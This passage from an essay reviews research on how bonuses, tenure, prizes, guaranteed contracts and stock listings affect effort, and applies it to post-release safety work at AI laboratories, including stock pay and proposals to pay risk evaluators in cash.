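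In another experiment, a computer decided how many maths problems each person had to do in the middle round. People who had to do nine out of ten chose maths 42% of the time straight afterwards, compared with 54% for people who had to do six. Receiving a bonus made no detectable difference. This suggests that the dip comes mostly from the hard work, and that a company could see it after a launch even if it pays no launch bonus. However, the result doesn't fit the rest explanation perfectly, because if people rest when they have worked hard for too little, the unpaid group should have slackened more than the paid group. Goswami suggests that the unpaid people weren't thinking about money at all, but this explanation came after the results were known.

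A short dip can still have lasting effects if people make long-term decisions during it. Goswami asked another 189 people to choose one activity for the whole last round. Without a break, 43% of the rewarded group chose maths, compared with 60% of the control group, and this difference cancelled out the gain from the bonus round. Among rewarded people who had a 90-second break before deciding, 64% chose maths. A company that asks its red team to pick their next projects the day after a launch may also be asking for long-term decisions during a dip.

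### Twelve weeks of bonuses for service technicians

*Shaping Habits in Organizations* (Grabe, Opitz and Sliwka, 2025) has the longest follow-up after a bonus. The experiment involved 15 firms whose technicians install and repair equipment for a large multinational company. The multinational wanted the technicians to ask customers about other products during visits and pass on sales leads, the names of customers who agreed to a sales call. Training and a commission on successful leads had made little difference.

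Starting in March 2023, a randomly chosen half of the technicians in each firm could earn €100 for reporting at least one lead a week for four weeks in a row. They could earn this up to three times during the twelve-week scheme, and the maximum of €300 was worth about 3.4% of their pay over the period. The researchers then followed both groups for twelve more weeks with no bonus. Their main analysis covers the 829 technicians who stayed until the end.

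Before the scheme, technicians in both groups reported about 1.3 leads a week, of which 0.5 led to a sale. The table shows the bonus's effect, adjusted for each group's starting level.

| Measure, per technician | During the bonus | In the 12 weeks after |
|---|---|---|
| Leads per week | +0.40 | +0.20 |
| Leads per week, counting all 923 technicians first assigned | +0.37 | +0.15 (not significant) |
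| Successful leads per week | +0.08 | +0.07 (weakly significant) |
| Weeks with at least one lead, out of 12 | +0.9 | +0.5 |
| Unbroken four-week runs | +0.23 | +0.04 (not significant) |

Leads rose by about 30% during the scheme, and half of that increase remained afterwards. The evidence for this later effect is weaker than the paper's abstract suggests. The estimate is +0.20 with a standard error of 0.10, so the 95% confidence interval runs from almost zero to about 0.39. The estimate falls to +0.15 when the researchers include everyone they first assigned, even people who left. Some of this fall is automatic, because about a tenth of each group left and the researchers count leavers as reporting no leads. Still, a drop below the starting level looks unlikely under either estimate.

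The technicians still earned commission after the bonus ended, but each successful lead earned them only about €22 on average, so 0.07 extra successes a week came to roughly €1.50. That sum seems too small to have kept them going, especially as the same commission had achieved so little before.

The extra leads were probably worse than usual while the bonus lasted. About 39% of leads produced a sale before the scheme. Dividing the extra sales by the extra leads gives only 21% during the scheme and 34%, close to normal, after it, though both figures are imprecise. The technicians received the bonus whether or not a lead produced a sale, so they had a reason to report doubtful ones. Customers didn't rate the technicians' visits any lower during or after the scheme. A laboratory that paid safety staff for each weekly check might get some checks of little value while the payments lasted, and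 a smaller amount of more useful checking once they stopped.

The bonus is a streak reward, which pays only for an unbroken run, so the value of a week's work depends on the weeks before it. Suppose a technician who tries has an 80% chance of getting a lead in any week. A lead in the first week is then worth €100 × 0.8³, or €51, because three more weeks have to go well. It is worth €64 in the second week, €80 in the third and €100 in the fourth, so the incentive grows towards the end. Losing the run after one missed week would be a serious drawback for safety staff, since someone who rightly missed a week of monitoring to handle an urgent incident would lose the bonus.

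After the payments stopped, technicians no longer completed more four-week streaks than the control group, but they still had more weeks with at least one lead.

### Why the technicians kept going

Four weeks after the bonuses ended, the researchers sent a survey to technicians in 12 of the 15 firms to test four explanations. Talking about products might have become automatic, or the technicians might have become better at selling. They might also have learned from the bonus what their employer wanted, or come to enjoy the conversations, which economists call an acquired taste.

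About 30% of the technicians replied. The groups did equally well on a short quiz about selling, which counts against improved skill, although a quiz can miss skills learned on the job. On a scale from 1 to 7, the bonus group rated its enjoyment of sales conversations at 4.8 and the control group at 4.2. This difference, 0.32 standard deviations, was the only statistically significant one among the four measures. The bonus group also reported enjoying phoning customers before a visit more than the control group did, although the scheme had not paid for those calls.

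Grabe and colleagues conclude that the technicians learned to like talking to customers, but acknowledge that the survey can't rule out habit or a clearer sense of the employer's priorities. The difference was 0.17 standard deviations for priorities and 0.12 for automatic behaviour, each with a standard error of about 0.13, so neither is reliably smaller than the difference for enjoyment. Even the control group rated selling as an important part of the job, at 5.4 out of 7, which counts against the idea that the bonus had told technicians what their employer wanted.

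The technicians started with little enthusiasm for selling, which left room for improvement. Grabe and colleagues expect rewards to do more harm where people are already motivated or where a strong norm favors doing the work unpaid. They cite a workplace experiment in which a bonus for perfect attendance backfired because it made absence seem more acceptable. In this respect, safety staff who already care about finding flaws are more like the employees with good attendance than the technicians.

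### What employees do on payday

The technicians' bonus ended, but many bonus schemes continue after each payment. Frankort and Avgoustaki (*Beyond Reward Expectancy*, 2022) studied one such scheme at a Greek web-hosting firm over 169 weeks between 2011 and 2014. Customer-support staff earned bonuses for answering calls, emails and online chats, and for good customer ratings on the emails and chats. The bonuses averaged about 10% of monthly base salary and were paid every three to seven weeks.

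Bayes Business School's *Do employees slack off after receiving their bonuses?* describes two reactions the researchers expected, refocusing and reciprocation. In refocusing, the payment reminds employees which tasks earn money, and they do more of them. In reciprocation, employees are grateful and work harder in general, including on tasks that earn no bonus.

There was no separate control group, so Frankort and Avgoustaki compared the firm with a forecast of itself. In simplified form, their model is

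yₜ = a + B · yₜ₋₁ + C · xₜ + eₜ

Here yₜ is a list of five figures for week t: performance on the rewarded tasks, sales, bonus payments, spending on search advertising, and the number of tweets the firm posted. The model predicts each figure from all five in the previous week and from xₜ, which represents outside influences such as holidays and the season. The error term eₜ is the variation left unexplained. The researchers then forecast the following weeks with and without an unusually large bonus payment and took the difference as the effect of the payment.

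Performance on the rewarded tasks didn't change noticeably after a payment, and daily data showed no noticeable change either. Sales, which earned the staff no bonus, rose in the week of the payment and the following week, then returned to normal. Calls also became longer for a few days, and staff more often asked the technical team to check their proposed solutions. The researchers roughly estimated that these reactions accounted for 1.8% of the firm's sales. Employees said in interviews that the bonus felt like their employer giving something back, which is consistent with reciprocity.

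The multitask problem suggests that staff would neglect work that earns no bonus, yet this work improved after payday. But the study covers one small firm, and sales would also rise around payday if managers tended to pay bonuses when business was picking up. The researchers say the timing was irregular for idiosyncratic reasons, and they find that payments help predict later sales even after accounting for past sales. This makes that explanation less likely but doesn't rule it out. The staff also started earning their next bonus immediately, whereas someone who has just received a release bonus may have nothing more to earn until the next launch.

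### What a red team might do after a release

The explanations make different predictions about a red team that has worked hard before a launch and received a bonus for it.

| Explanation | Red-team effort in the weeks after release |
|---|---|
| Rest | Falls for a short time, more after a harder push, and recovers after a break |
| Loss of intrinsic motivation | Falls and stays low, especially after a large bonus |
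| The next reward is far away | Returns to an ordinary pace, then rises as the next launch approaches |
| Learning that one can succeed | Starts higher than after the previous launch, if the team found serious flaws this time |
| Acquired taste | Stays higher on tasks that staff disliked until the bonus made them try |

Rest is the explanation with the best experimental support for a dip in effort immediately after a reward. If it is the main cause, a few days off after a launch would help more than a new bonus for post-release work, but someone else would have to watch the model then. The spelling experiment also suggests that red-teamers who are tired of attacking a model might be willing to do other safety work, such as writing up their findings or checking fixes.

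Goswami's results are evidence against a lasting loss of motivation, but his participants rated the maths problems at only about 6 out of 9 for interest, so they had less enthusiasm to lose than someone who chose a career in AI safety. A red-teamer who starts to see attacking the model as something done for the launch bonus might stop when the bonus ends, and time off wouldn't restore their motivation.

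Learning from success depends on whether engineers repair the flaws that a red team reports. If many flaws went unrepaired, the team's members would learn that further attacks achieve little. An acquired taste is more likely to matter for monitoring, since many people who enjoy breaking into a model would find reviewing alerts dull. A temporary bonus for taking turns at alert review might leave some of them more willing to do it after it ends, as happened with the technicians and their sales conversations.

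A company could test some of this cheaply by giving a random half of its red team a week off right after a release, then comparing how many attacks each half attempts in the second and third weeks. If tiredness is the problem, the people who had the week off should return to their usual level sooner. If both halves stay well below that level for months, rest probably won't fix the problem.

### Short, countable and routine tasks

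It is difficult to say how long a dip would last at an AI laboratory. In Goswami's experiment, the dip lasted about 90 seconds after a bonus round of about five minutes, or 30% as long. At the same proportion, the dip after a four-week push before a launch would last a little over eight days, or 12% to 20% of the six to ten weeks between recent Anthropic releases. Nobody has tested whether dips grow in proportion like this. A person can recover from five minutes of arithmetic by watching adverts, but recovering from a month of late nights may take much longer.

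The researchers could also count nearly everything that mattered to them, such as correct answers to maths problems or the number of sales leads. The number of flaws a red-teamer finds, however, is a poor measure of effort because it also depends on luck. Attempted attacks are easier to count, but people can make many attempts without thinking hard about any of them. If safety staff completed the same number of checks after a release but did them less carefully, measures like the ones in these experiments would not detect the change.

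Routine work is easier to keep up after a bonus ends. The technicians met new customers every day and could ask each of them much the same question. Some monitoring is similarly repetitive, but a red team has to invent new attacks as the old ones stop working. People who have come to like the work might keep trying, but they would still need new ideas.

The motives differ as well. Goswami reviewed earlier field studies, mostly of rewards for healthy behaviour such as exercise, and found that larger temporary rewards tended to leave a lasting improvement, while smaller ones tended to leave none. He excluded studies of work done for other people's benefit, such as giving blood, where payment may have different effects. Many safety staff would say their own work is done for other people's benefit.

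Finally, participants in these experiments had time to recover. Goswami's participants had a single bonus round, and the technicians had twelve weeks without a bonus before the researchers stopped comparing the groups. Red-teamers, however, may begin preparing for the next launch while still tired from the last one. None of these studies repeated the cycle of a hard push and a release often enough to test whether people keep recovering.

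## Researchers and companies after tenure, medals, long contracts and stock-market listings

The experiments on bonuses followed people for minutes or weeks after the reward ended, while career studies can follow skilled people for five years or more after a much larger milestone, such as a professor's tenure or a company's stock-market listing. These milestones aren't assigned at random, so researchers compare those who reached one with those who narrowly missed it or reached it at a different time.

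Most of these studies count a single kind of output, such as papers or patents. The count can fall because people work less (slackening), put their effort into something new (switching), or go to another employer (leaving). These are different problems for a company that wants people to keep looking after a released model.

### Tenure at American universities

Tenure is a job for life, which US universities offer to professors who pass a review after several years on trial. Those who fail generally have to leave, so the pressure to publish is intense before the review and much weaker after it. In *Tenure and Research Trajectories*, Tripodi, Zheng and colleagues (2024) followed 12,611 academics in 15 disciplines who got tenure between 2012 and 2015. They counted each academic's papers in the five years before and after tenure, and used promotion from assistant to associate professor as the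 sign of tenure.

On average, academics published more each year until the year before tenure, then their output levelled off close to that peak. Output fell after tenure in business, economics, mathematics, sociology and political science, but stayed high in the other ten disciplines, which include biology and chemistry.

Those ten disciplines mostly work through laboratories, where a professor raises grants and publishes with a team of students and junior researchers who can keep producing papers even if the professor slows down. When Tripodi and colleagues counted only the papers on which the professor was the last author, the usual place for the head of a laboratory, output still held steady. This confirms that the laboratories stayed productive, but the professors themselves may have worked less. Paper counts are a better measure of individual effort in mathematics.

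Hardly anyone stopped publishing. In the laboratory disciplines, most academics published more per year in the five years after tenure than in the five years before. But this comparison favors the later period, because the earlier average includes the slow first years. Someone who published 2, 3, 4, 5 and 6 papers in the years before tenure and then 6 every year would raise their average from 4 to 6 without speeding up after tenure. The decline outside the laboratory disciplines is more striking because most academics there fell below an average that included their slow years.

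Academics also wrote fewer "hit" papers after tenure, defined as the 5% most cited in their subfield and year. But their papers more often cited unusual combinations of journals, which Tripodi and colleagues use as a measure of novelty. When they compared each academic's papers within the same subfield, the chance of a novel paper was 1.6 percentage points higher after tenure. Within the same journal, the difference was 0.7 points. These changes are small, and novelty rose gradually with no obvious break at tenure, so growing experience could explain the rise just as well as job security.

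About two thirds of academics took up at least one new topic in the five years after tenure, and about a third dropped at least one. Nearly all of them also kept working on an earlier topic. The number of papers on pre-tenure topics rises and then falls in every discipline, including the laboratory ones, so new topics kept the laboratory totals high. Some of this decline would be expected after any date in a career, because work on the topics begun by then tends to dwindle.

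Switching topics may also have been a sensible choice. When academics started a new topic after tenure, their papers on it were more likely to be hits than their later papers on old topics. Tripodi and colleagues think the old areas may have been yielding less. A red team can face the same situation once it has found the easier flaws in a model.

Age is unlikely to explain the break in publication rates at tenure, even though researchers' output might level off at that stage of a career anyway. The break came at tenure both for people who got it six years after their doctorate and for people who waited fourteen. Researchers with similar doctorates who didn't get tenure in the period, who moved to Europe or who joined US government organisations showed only smooth changes.

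Two other explanations are harder to dismiss. A lucky run of papers just before the review makes tenure more likely, and the main sample includes only people who got it, so some of them would have published less afterwards whatever their contract. Tenured professors also do more committee work and mentoring, which paper counts don't measure. Tripodi and colleagues call their results correlational. In Kellogg Insight's *Is Tenure a Golden Age for Research?* (2025), Tripodi suggests that the results may apply to some extent to other organisations that try to balance output and risk-taking, but his co-author Dashun Wang says the implications are clearer for scientific careers.

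### The Fields Medal

Mathematicians regard the Fields Medal as their highest honour. The International Congress of Mathematicians awards it every four years to two to four people under 40. It comes with only $15,000, but winners can expect better job offers and more research funding. In *Prizes and Productivity*, Borjas and Doran (2013) compared 47 winners with 43 contenders, each of whom had heavily cited early work and at least one of six other major prizes.

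Luck plays some part in who wins the Fields Medal. The mathematician Oded Schramm was born in December 1961, three weeks too early to qualify in 2002. According to his New York Times obituary, he would almost certainly have won otherwise. Because of accidents like this, contenders who didn't win are a better comparison group for the winners than ordinary mathematicians are.

In simplified form, the model is

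papers = person + year + α · After + β · (After × Winner) + age + error

The "person" and "year" terms account for each mathematician's usual output and for changes in publishing over time. α is the change for contenders once they can no longer win, and β is the additional change for winners after the medal. Borjas and Doran estimated β at −1.4 papers a year, with a 95% confidence interval from about −2.7 to just below zero. On a logarithmic scale, leaving out years in which someone published nothing, they estimated the fall at 24%. The winners' later papers also received fewer citations each.

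This is a fall relative to the contenders, and the raw averages look less dramatic.

| Papers per year | Ages 20–39 | Ages 40–59 |
|---|---|---|
| Medal winners | 3.3 | 2.9 |
| Contenders | 3.4 | 4.1 |

The winners' average fell by 0.4 papers a year while the contenders' average rose by 0.7, so more than half of the gap comes from contenders publishing more. If the contenders are a good guide to how the winners would have done without the medal, winning still reduced their output by about a paper a year. But some contenders may have worked harder because they had missed out, in which case part of the gap is an effect of not winning the medal.

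The choice of contenders could also have produced the result. Two of the six prizes used to select them, the Abel and the Wolf, usually come late in a career, so a mathematician whose output fell early would be less likely to be included. Borjas and Doran removed winners of either prize from both groups and got similar results.

Borjas and Doran then examined what the winners were doing instead. The American Mathematical Society sorts papers into 73 fields. For each mathematician, they defined a familiar area as the two fields in which that person had published most before the medal year, plus up to 15 fields closely related to each. Before that year, about 5% of papers by both winners and contenders fell outside this area. Afterwards, the share was about 10% for contenders and 25% for winners.

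Papers in an unfamiliar field took about 0.2 years longer to appear than other papers. Borjas and Doran used this delay to estimate how much of the fall came from switching:

1. The medal raised the chance that a paper was in an unfamiliar field by about 15 percentage points.
2. At four papers a year, that makes 0.15 × 4 = 0.6 more unfamiliar papers a year.
3. The extra time is 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.12 years, or 12% of a working year.

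Output fell by 24%, so switching accounts for about half of the fall. This rough estimate assumes four papers a year, the rate at which mathematicians published around the time of the medal. At the winners' later rate of about three, the extra time is 9% of a year, and switching accounts for a little over a third of the fall.

The rest of the decline may come from winners working less, but Borjas and Doran had no record of anyone's hours. Winners don't seem to have spent the time supervising students, because they took on slightly fewer after the medal than the contenders did. They could have spent some of it on travel, lectures and advisory work.

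Switching fields also produced some valuable mathematics. Stephen Smale, who won the medal after solving a famous problem in topology, turned to studying oscillators and helped build the mathematical foundations of chaos theory. A mathematician can leave a field for a few years without doing it much harm, but researchers can't postpone safety work on a released model in the same way, because customers are already using it.

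Prizes don't always have this effect. Borjas and Doran cite a study in which economists became more productive after winning the John Bates Clark Medal. They suspect that the economics committee can spot people whose unfinished work is promising, while a mathematics committee has to judge proofs that already exist.

### Guaranteed contracts in basketball

A team in the National Basketball Association (NBA) has to pay a player on a guaranteed contract even if he plays badly. Stiroh (2007), in *Playing for Keeps*, tested whether this affects effort using data on players in the 1980s and 1990s, and found that performance improved significantly in the year before a player signed a multi-year contract and declined afterwards. Owsik and Tan, in a later NBA paper, note that a better final year also led to a more lucrative contract, so players had good reason to try harder.

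Luck can produce the same pattern as reduced effort, although reduced effort is the natural interpretation because a player under contract has few ways to switch to other work or leave. Suppose a player of constant ability and effort averages 15 points a game over his career, with good years at 17 and bad years at 13. Teams mostly offer long contracts to players who have just had a good year. The typical signer will then average 15 points before the contract year, 17 during it and 15 afterwards, even though his effort hasn't changed.

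Statisticians call this regression to the mean. Borjas and Doran dealt with it by choosing contenders whose early records were as strong as the winners'. A similar study in basketball would compare players who had just signed new contracts with players who had an equally good season in the middle of a contract. If both groups fell back just as far the next year, the new contract couldn't be the reason.

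Studies disagree about whether players slacken after signing. Pedicelli (2015) lists three that found slackening, including Stiroh's, and two that did not. Another NBA study, by Berri and Krautmann (2006), reached different answers depending on the method, according to Pedicelli. Fischer's (2023) student thesis, which compares each player with himself, also found better performance in the last year of a contract, but on average performance rose again in the first year after signing. Players with larger pay rises did worse, which Fischer treats as weak evidence of slackening.

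Psychologists explain the same rise and fall differently. The University of Missouri's *Athletes' performance declines following contract years, researchers show* (2014) describes a study of what the researchers call the contract year syndrome. According to Science 2.0, the study covered more than 230 basketball and baseball players over ten years. The researchers argue that playing for a contract damages a player's intrinsic motivation. The luck problem affects this study too, because the statistics look the same whether a player has lost interest in the game or is having an ordinary year after a good one.

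A study of long contracts in baseball found that players slacken less than fans suppose. One of its authors told Newswise that players are unlikely to stop trying during a game, but he thought they were more likely to prepare less, by skipping weight training or spending less time on video analysis. Safety staff could slacken similarly. A researcher might answer every alert on a released model but stop reading about new kinds of attack, and nobody would notice until one of those attacks worked.

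### Companies that listed on the stock market

When a private company lists on the stock market, outside investors can buy its shares and early employees can usually sell theirs. Bernstein (2015), in *Does Going Public Affect Innovation?*, studied what happened to inventors and their patents afterwards. The data covered nearly 2,000 companies (Stanford GSB, 2013).

Companies often list just after a breakthrough, so their research might have become less original even without listing. Bernstein therefore compared companies that completed a listing with companies that applied for one and then withdrew. The two groups were at a similar stage, but the comparison has its own bias because a company may withdraw when its prospects are poor.

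To get around this, Bernstein used movements in the NASDAQ, a US stock index with many technology companies, in the two months after each company applied to list. A fall in the index makes companies more likely to withdraw their applications, even if nothing about their research has changed. He compared companies that applied in the same year but faced different index movements, and attributed the later differences in their patents to listing. This is valid only if two months of share prices don't affect five years of research in some other way. As a check, he looked at index movements at times when they couldn't have changed the decision to list, and found no effect on later innovation.

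Listing on a stock market reduced the quality of a company's patents, measured by how often later patents cited them, by about 40% over five years, but didn't change the number of patents. An earlier draft, *Does Going Public Affect Innovation?* (Bernstein, 2011), put the decline at 50%, so the estimate depends somewhat on the analysis.

Some of the decline came from departures. Dworin reports that inventors were roughly 18% more likely to leave after a listing and more likely to start new companies. One possible reason is that early employees had just made a lot of money from their shares. But departures can't explain the whole decline, because the inventors who stayed also did less original work. Third Way, a think tank, puts the fall in the quality of their patents at 48%.

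The companies replaced some of what they had lost by hiring new inventors and buying other businesses. Bernstein found that purchased patents made up almost a third of their portfolios in the five years after listing. These patents were better than the ones the companies produced themselves. The size of the portfolio alone would not have shown the departures or the change in the remaining inventors' work.

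Managers of listed companies may choose safer projects because they worry about their own careers. Bernstein's evidence favors this explanation over the idea that the inventors who stayed slackened because they were rich. Alternatively, the new capital may have let companies concentrate on selling what they had already invented. In either case, inventors could be working as hard as before, but on more conventional projects because their managers told them to. Their work may also have suffered because talented colleagues left.

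The estimate comes from companies whose decision to list depended on a few weeks of share prices. An AI laboratory that would list regardless of the market might react differently to listing. Patents are also a poor record of safety work, so for AI laboratories the study's evidence about departures and managers' choices is more useful than its 40% figure.

### Slackening, switching or leaving after a release

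The earlier example of a ten-person team compared slackening with transfers to other work. A simple formula adds leaving:

H = N · h · s

H is the total hours the team spends on the released model each week. N is the number of team members still at the company, h is the hours each one works per week, and s is the share of those hours spent on the released model. N falls when people leave, h falls when they work fewer hours, and s falls when they switch to other work.

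In a hypothetical example, ten people each work 40 hours a week just after a release and spend half of that time on the released model, for a total of 200 hours. Two months later, one person has left, and the other nine each work 38 hours a week and spend a quarter of that time on the model, for a total of 85.5 hours. The departure alone would have reduced the total to 180 hours, the shorter week alone to 190, and the shift to other work alone to 100.

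A safety researcher who has just shipped a model probably switches to the next one. That model is already under way, it offers new problems, and managers may ask for help with it. A Fields medalist who moves to a new field makes a similar switch, but does so by choice, while the researcher may have no say.

Researchers have less incentive to slacken after a release than after getting tenure or a guaranteed contract. Tenure and guaranteed contracts protect people who do less, but a release does not, and researchers still face another performance review. Tiredness could cause a short dip, as in the bonus experiments, even if incentives stay the same. There is more reason to expect employees to leave after a stock-market listing than after a release, because a listing can make them rich on a particular day.

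This argument is based on incentives, and nobody can yet check it against records of the work. The accounts that OpenAI and Anthropic have published, discussed earlier, don't show how individual researchers divide their hours between old and new models. A team's results aren't enough to test the argument either, because when a red team reports fewer flaws in an old model, its members may have worked less hard or switched to newer models, or the remaining flaws may be harder to find.

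A laboratory could borrow Bernstein's approach by comparing a team that has launched a model with one whose launch was delayed for reasons unrelated to safety, such as a shortage of computing power. The delayed team has worked about as hard but has not reached the milestone. The laboratory could track how both teams divide their time over the following weeks, including time on older models that customers still use. If the team that launched works shorter hours, that would suggest slackening. If it works the same hours but spends fewer of them on older models, that would suggest switching. The comparison would need data from several launches, because a single team is too small to separate a pattern from chance.

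## Stock awards at AI laboratories

OpenAI and Anthropic pay their staff largely in stock. Unvested stock gives safety staff who know a company's released models a reason to stay. But stock can lose value when someone reveals a serious flaw in one of those models, so the people best placed to find flaws may lose money by reporting them.

### OpenAI's award of August 2025

The day before OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, its chief executive, Sam Altman, told staff on Slack that about 1,000 of them, roughly a third of the full-time workforce, would receive a large award on top of their normal pay. The Verge first reported the message, and NDTV's *OpenAI Announces Quarterly Bonuses To 1,000 Employees Amid GPT-5 Rollout* relays the details. The award was for researchers and software engineers in applied engineering, scaling and safety. Top researchers would get several million dollars and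 engineers hundreds of thousands, paid quarterly over two years in stock, cash or both.

Altman's message gave "movement in the market" for technical staff as the reason for the payouts, although their timing suggests a launch bonus. Gülen (2025), in *OpenAI offers one-time payouts to retain key AI talent*, adds that OpenAI had been considering the change for several weeks. The company had recently lost several researchers to Meta. It was also paying for the next two years of employment, by the end of which GPT-5 would be an old model.

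OpenAI's ordinary stock pay already averaged about $1.5 million per employee (Fortune, 2026), roughly six times what Google paid when it went public in the early 2000s, after adjusting for inflation. Stock pay came to about 46% of OpenAI's annual revenue. A few very large grants to leading researchers can raise an average like this, so a typical member of the safety staff may receive much less.

Anthropic's filings for its stock-market listing allow a similar estimate. The company grants restricted stock units, which become shares once the holder meets certain conditions, usually including four years of service. According to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic IPO Puts $26.8 Billion In Unrecognised Employee Stock Costs In Focus*, on June 30, 2026 Anthropic still had $23.7 billion of their cost to record in its accounts, over an average of about 2.1 years. Zvi's *Anthropic Files Its S-1* gives a headcount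 of about 5,300 at the end of September. Dividing the cost by the headcount gives roughly $4.5 million of unearned stock per employee. This figure is approximate because some of the units belong to people who aren't employees and the two numbers are from different dates.

### The end of OpenAI's vesting cliff

OpenAI made its stock easier to earn in December 2025, when it told staff that it was ending the vesting cliff for new hires. The cliff was six months long by then, because OpenAI had cut it from the industry's standard 12 months in April 2025, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI to End Equity Vesting Period for Employees, WSJ Says* (2025). Nusca (2025), in *Amid talent war, OpenAI ends new hire vesting restriction*, also gives six months, but Walker (2025), in *OpenAI Eliminates the 1-Year Vesting Cliff for Employees*, describes the cliff as a year.

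Without a cliff, the engineer in the earlier example would keep 11,000 of her 48,000 shares if she left after eleven months, instead of none.

Fidji Simo, who runs OpenAI's applications business, told staff that the change should encourage new employees to take risks without fearing dismissal before their first stock vests. A new red-teamer who reports an unwelcome flaw also takes a risk, though Simo may have been thinking mostly of ambitious technical projects.

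The drawback is that new staff can leave sooner. Walker analyses pay data at Carta, a company that manages share ownership for startups. He notes that startups have for decades used the one-year cliff to retain people. He thinks OpenAI now worries more about failing to hire someone than about that person leaving after six months with a lot of money.

### What an award for staying pays for

Suppose a safety engineer receives a $1.6 million award, paid in eight equal quarterly instalments. If she leaves, she forfeits any unpaid instalments, as is normal with a retention award. The amount is invented, but OpenAI used this payment schedule in August 2025.

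| Quarters completed | Received so far | Lost by leaving now |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | $0 | $1.6 million |
| 2 | $400,000 | $1.2 million |
| 4 | $800,000 | $800,000 |
| 6 | $1.2 million | $400,000 |
| 8 | $1.6 million | $0 |

After two quarters, a rival company would have to offer her about $1.2 million on top of her usual pay to make up for what she would lose. After seven quarters, $200,000 would be enough. Her financial incentive to stay therefore shrinks over time and ends on a date that recruiters can work out. A company can prevent this by making a new award before the old one runs out.

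This schedule suits post-release work because it is not tied to launches. At Anthropic's recent pace of one release every six to ten weeks, two years would include 10 to 17 releases, and the engineer would have no special reason to leave after any of them.

The award discourages her from leaving the laboratory, but she gets the same $200,000 a quarter if she moves to work on the next launch or works shorter hours.

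She also gets the same pay for good and poor post-release work, as long as she isn't dismissed. She receives $200,000 whether she investigates every alert carefully or skims them and closes the doubtful ones.

The possibility of dismissal gives her some incentive. With $1.2 million outstanding, each extra percentage point of risk of losing her job costs her $12,000 on average. That is a good reason to avoid carelessness that a manager would notice, but managers rarely notice when someone reviews alerts badly. It is also a reason to avoid annoying them, and reporting a serious flaw may do that.

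### The proposal to pay risk evaluators in cash

Adam Scholl argued in *Pay Risk Evaluators in Cash, Not Equity*, a 2024 essay on the forum LessWrong, that stock creates an extreme conflict of interest for the people who judge whether a model is safe. Nearly all staff at AI companies, including these evaluators, receive much of their pay in stock, which will probably lose value if the company stops building and releasing models. An evaluator who warns that a model is unsafe therefore risks losing a great deal of money. Scholl proposes paying evaluators in cash instead.

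He was writing about decisions to build and release models, but the argument also applies after release. Suppose a red-teamer owns $3 million of stock and finds a flaw in a model that customers are using. If disclosing the flaw would cut the stock's value by 2%, she would lose $60,000 by reporting it, whereas she would lose nothing if she held the same wealth in cash. Five hundred colleagues with similar holdings would lose $30 million between them, so her report might also be unpopular at work.

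This calculation assumes that nobody else would discover the flaw. Suppose an attack may expose it, and the scandal would then cut the value of her stock by 6%, or $180,000. If the chance of that is one in three, staying silent also costs her $60,000 on average. If the chance is higher, she is financially better off reporting now. Stock therefore discourages her mainly from reporting flaws that outsiders are unlikely to discover or trace back to the company.

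Most flaws never affect the company's value. For example, a red-teamer may report a way around a filter, and an engineer fixes it without investors hearing about it. The conflict of interest from owning stock matters when a report could lead the company to withdraw a model, delay the next one or warn the public. These cases are uncommon, but silence does the most harm in them.

### The replies to Scholl

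Among several objections to the essay, one commenter, who had once made a similar proposal, gave the strongest counterargument they knew. If evaluators own as much stock as everyone else, their warnings are more believable because giving them costs money. In the example, colleagues know that the red-teamer is giving up $60,000, so they can assume she thinks the flaw is serious. They may take a warning less seriously if it comes from an evaluator who owns no stock and so loses no money by raising the alarm.

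A cost high enough to make warnings credible will also prevent some of them. Suppose ten evaluators each find a serious flaw, and six of them care enough to give up $60,000 to warn the company. The company then gets six convincing warnings and misses four real flaws. Whether it is better off depends on how many of the ten warnings it would have believed if they had cost the evaluators nothing.

Another commenter disagreed with the counterargument. They argued that an evaluator should estimate the risk as objectively as possible, and the company should then do what it has already promised to do at that level of risk. In their view, if the company's response depends on how much the evaluator has sacrificed, its system for managing risk is broken. The first commenter agreed but didn't expect AI companies to have a system that good, and still concluded that companies should pay risk evaluators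 in cash.

Another argument for stock was that it might lead colleagues to see evaluators as ordinary employees rather than rivals, and so to accept costly decisions from them more readily. This is plausible, though nobody in the discussion had evidence for it. However, an evaluator who feels close to the team may also be slower to report something that hurts it.

Despite the objection about expense, a large laboratory could probably afford to replace stock with cash for its evaluators, as Scholl proposed. A commenter estimated that the large laboratories paid mid-level engineers and researchers $800,000 to $900,000 a year, about two thirds of it in stock. Replacing that stock with cash would cost around $600 million a year for a thousand people, but about $30 million for 50 evaluators. At OpenAI's later average of $1.5 million in stock per person, the cost for 50 evaluators would be $75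 million a year. Zvi reports that Anthropic held $112.4 billion in cash and cash equivalents on June 30, 2026.

Evaluators may dislike being paid in cash instead of stock more than their employer does. In late 2024, OpenAI was worth $157 billion, according to Goldman (2024). Two years later it was seeking investment at a valuation of $1.25 trillion, about eight times as much. The share price will have risen less, because OpenAI has issued new shares since then, but someone who took cash in 2024 would still have missed a very large gain. If only safety staff had to take cash, some would probably try to move to teams that still received stock.

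A company would also have to decide who counts as an evaluator. Commenters pointed out that a separate pay category makes it harder for people to move in and out of the role. After a release, the category could include everyone who reviews alerts, attacks the model or handles incidents, and the managers who decide whether to withdraw it. If only junior staff are paid in cash instead of stock, they still report their findings to someone whose wealth depends on the share price.

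One commenter in the discussion suggested paying evaluators nothing until they could prove they were right, and then giving them a huge prize. Others replied that this would exclude capable people who need an income. Another idea was "windfall equity", which would pay out only if AI turned out to be safe and greatly improved the world. This equity would reward the right outcome, but it would give a red-teamer little incentive to check a particular model carefully, because a month of their work has almost no effect on that outcome.

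### OpenAI's exit agreements

Some people leaving OpenAI in 2024 risked losing their stock altogether, a much larger threat than a 2% fall in the share price. In May of that year, Kelsey Piper reported in Vox that OpenAI asked departing employees to sign an agreement not to criticise the company. If they refused to sign, or later broke the agreement, they could lose vested stock.

For someone with $3 million of vested stock, that raises the possible cost of speaking out from $60,000 to the full $3 million. It works like a clawback triggered by criticism of the company instead of bad work. The agreements also covered people who had little else to fear from OpenAI because they had already left and couldn't be dismissed. Former safety staff may know about weaknesses in a released model long after they stop working on it.

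Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who left in 2024, refused to sign. He told The New York Times that his vested stock was worth about $1.7 million, which was most of what he owned. After the Vox report, Altman said that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested stock and that the provision should never have been in its documents. The company then released former employees from the restriction on criticism. Even if OpenAI never took back any stock, the threat of losing it may still have kept former employees from criticizing the company.

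### Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic

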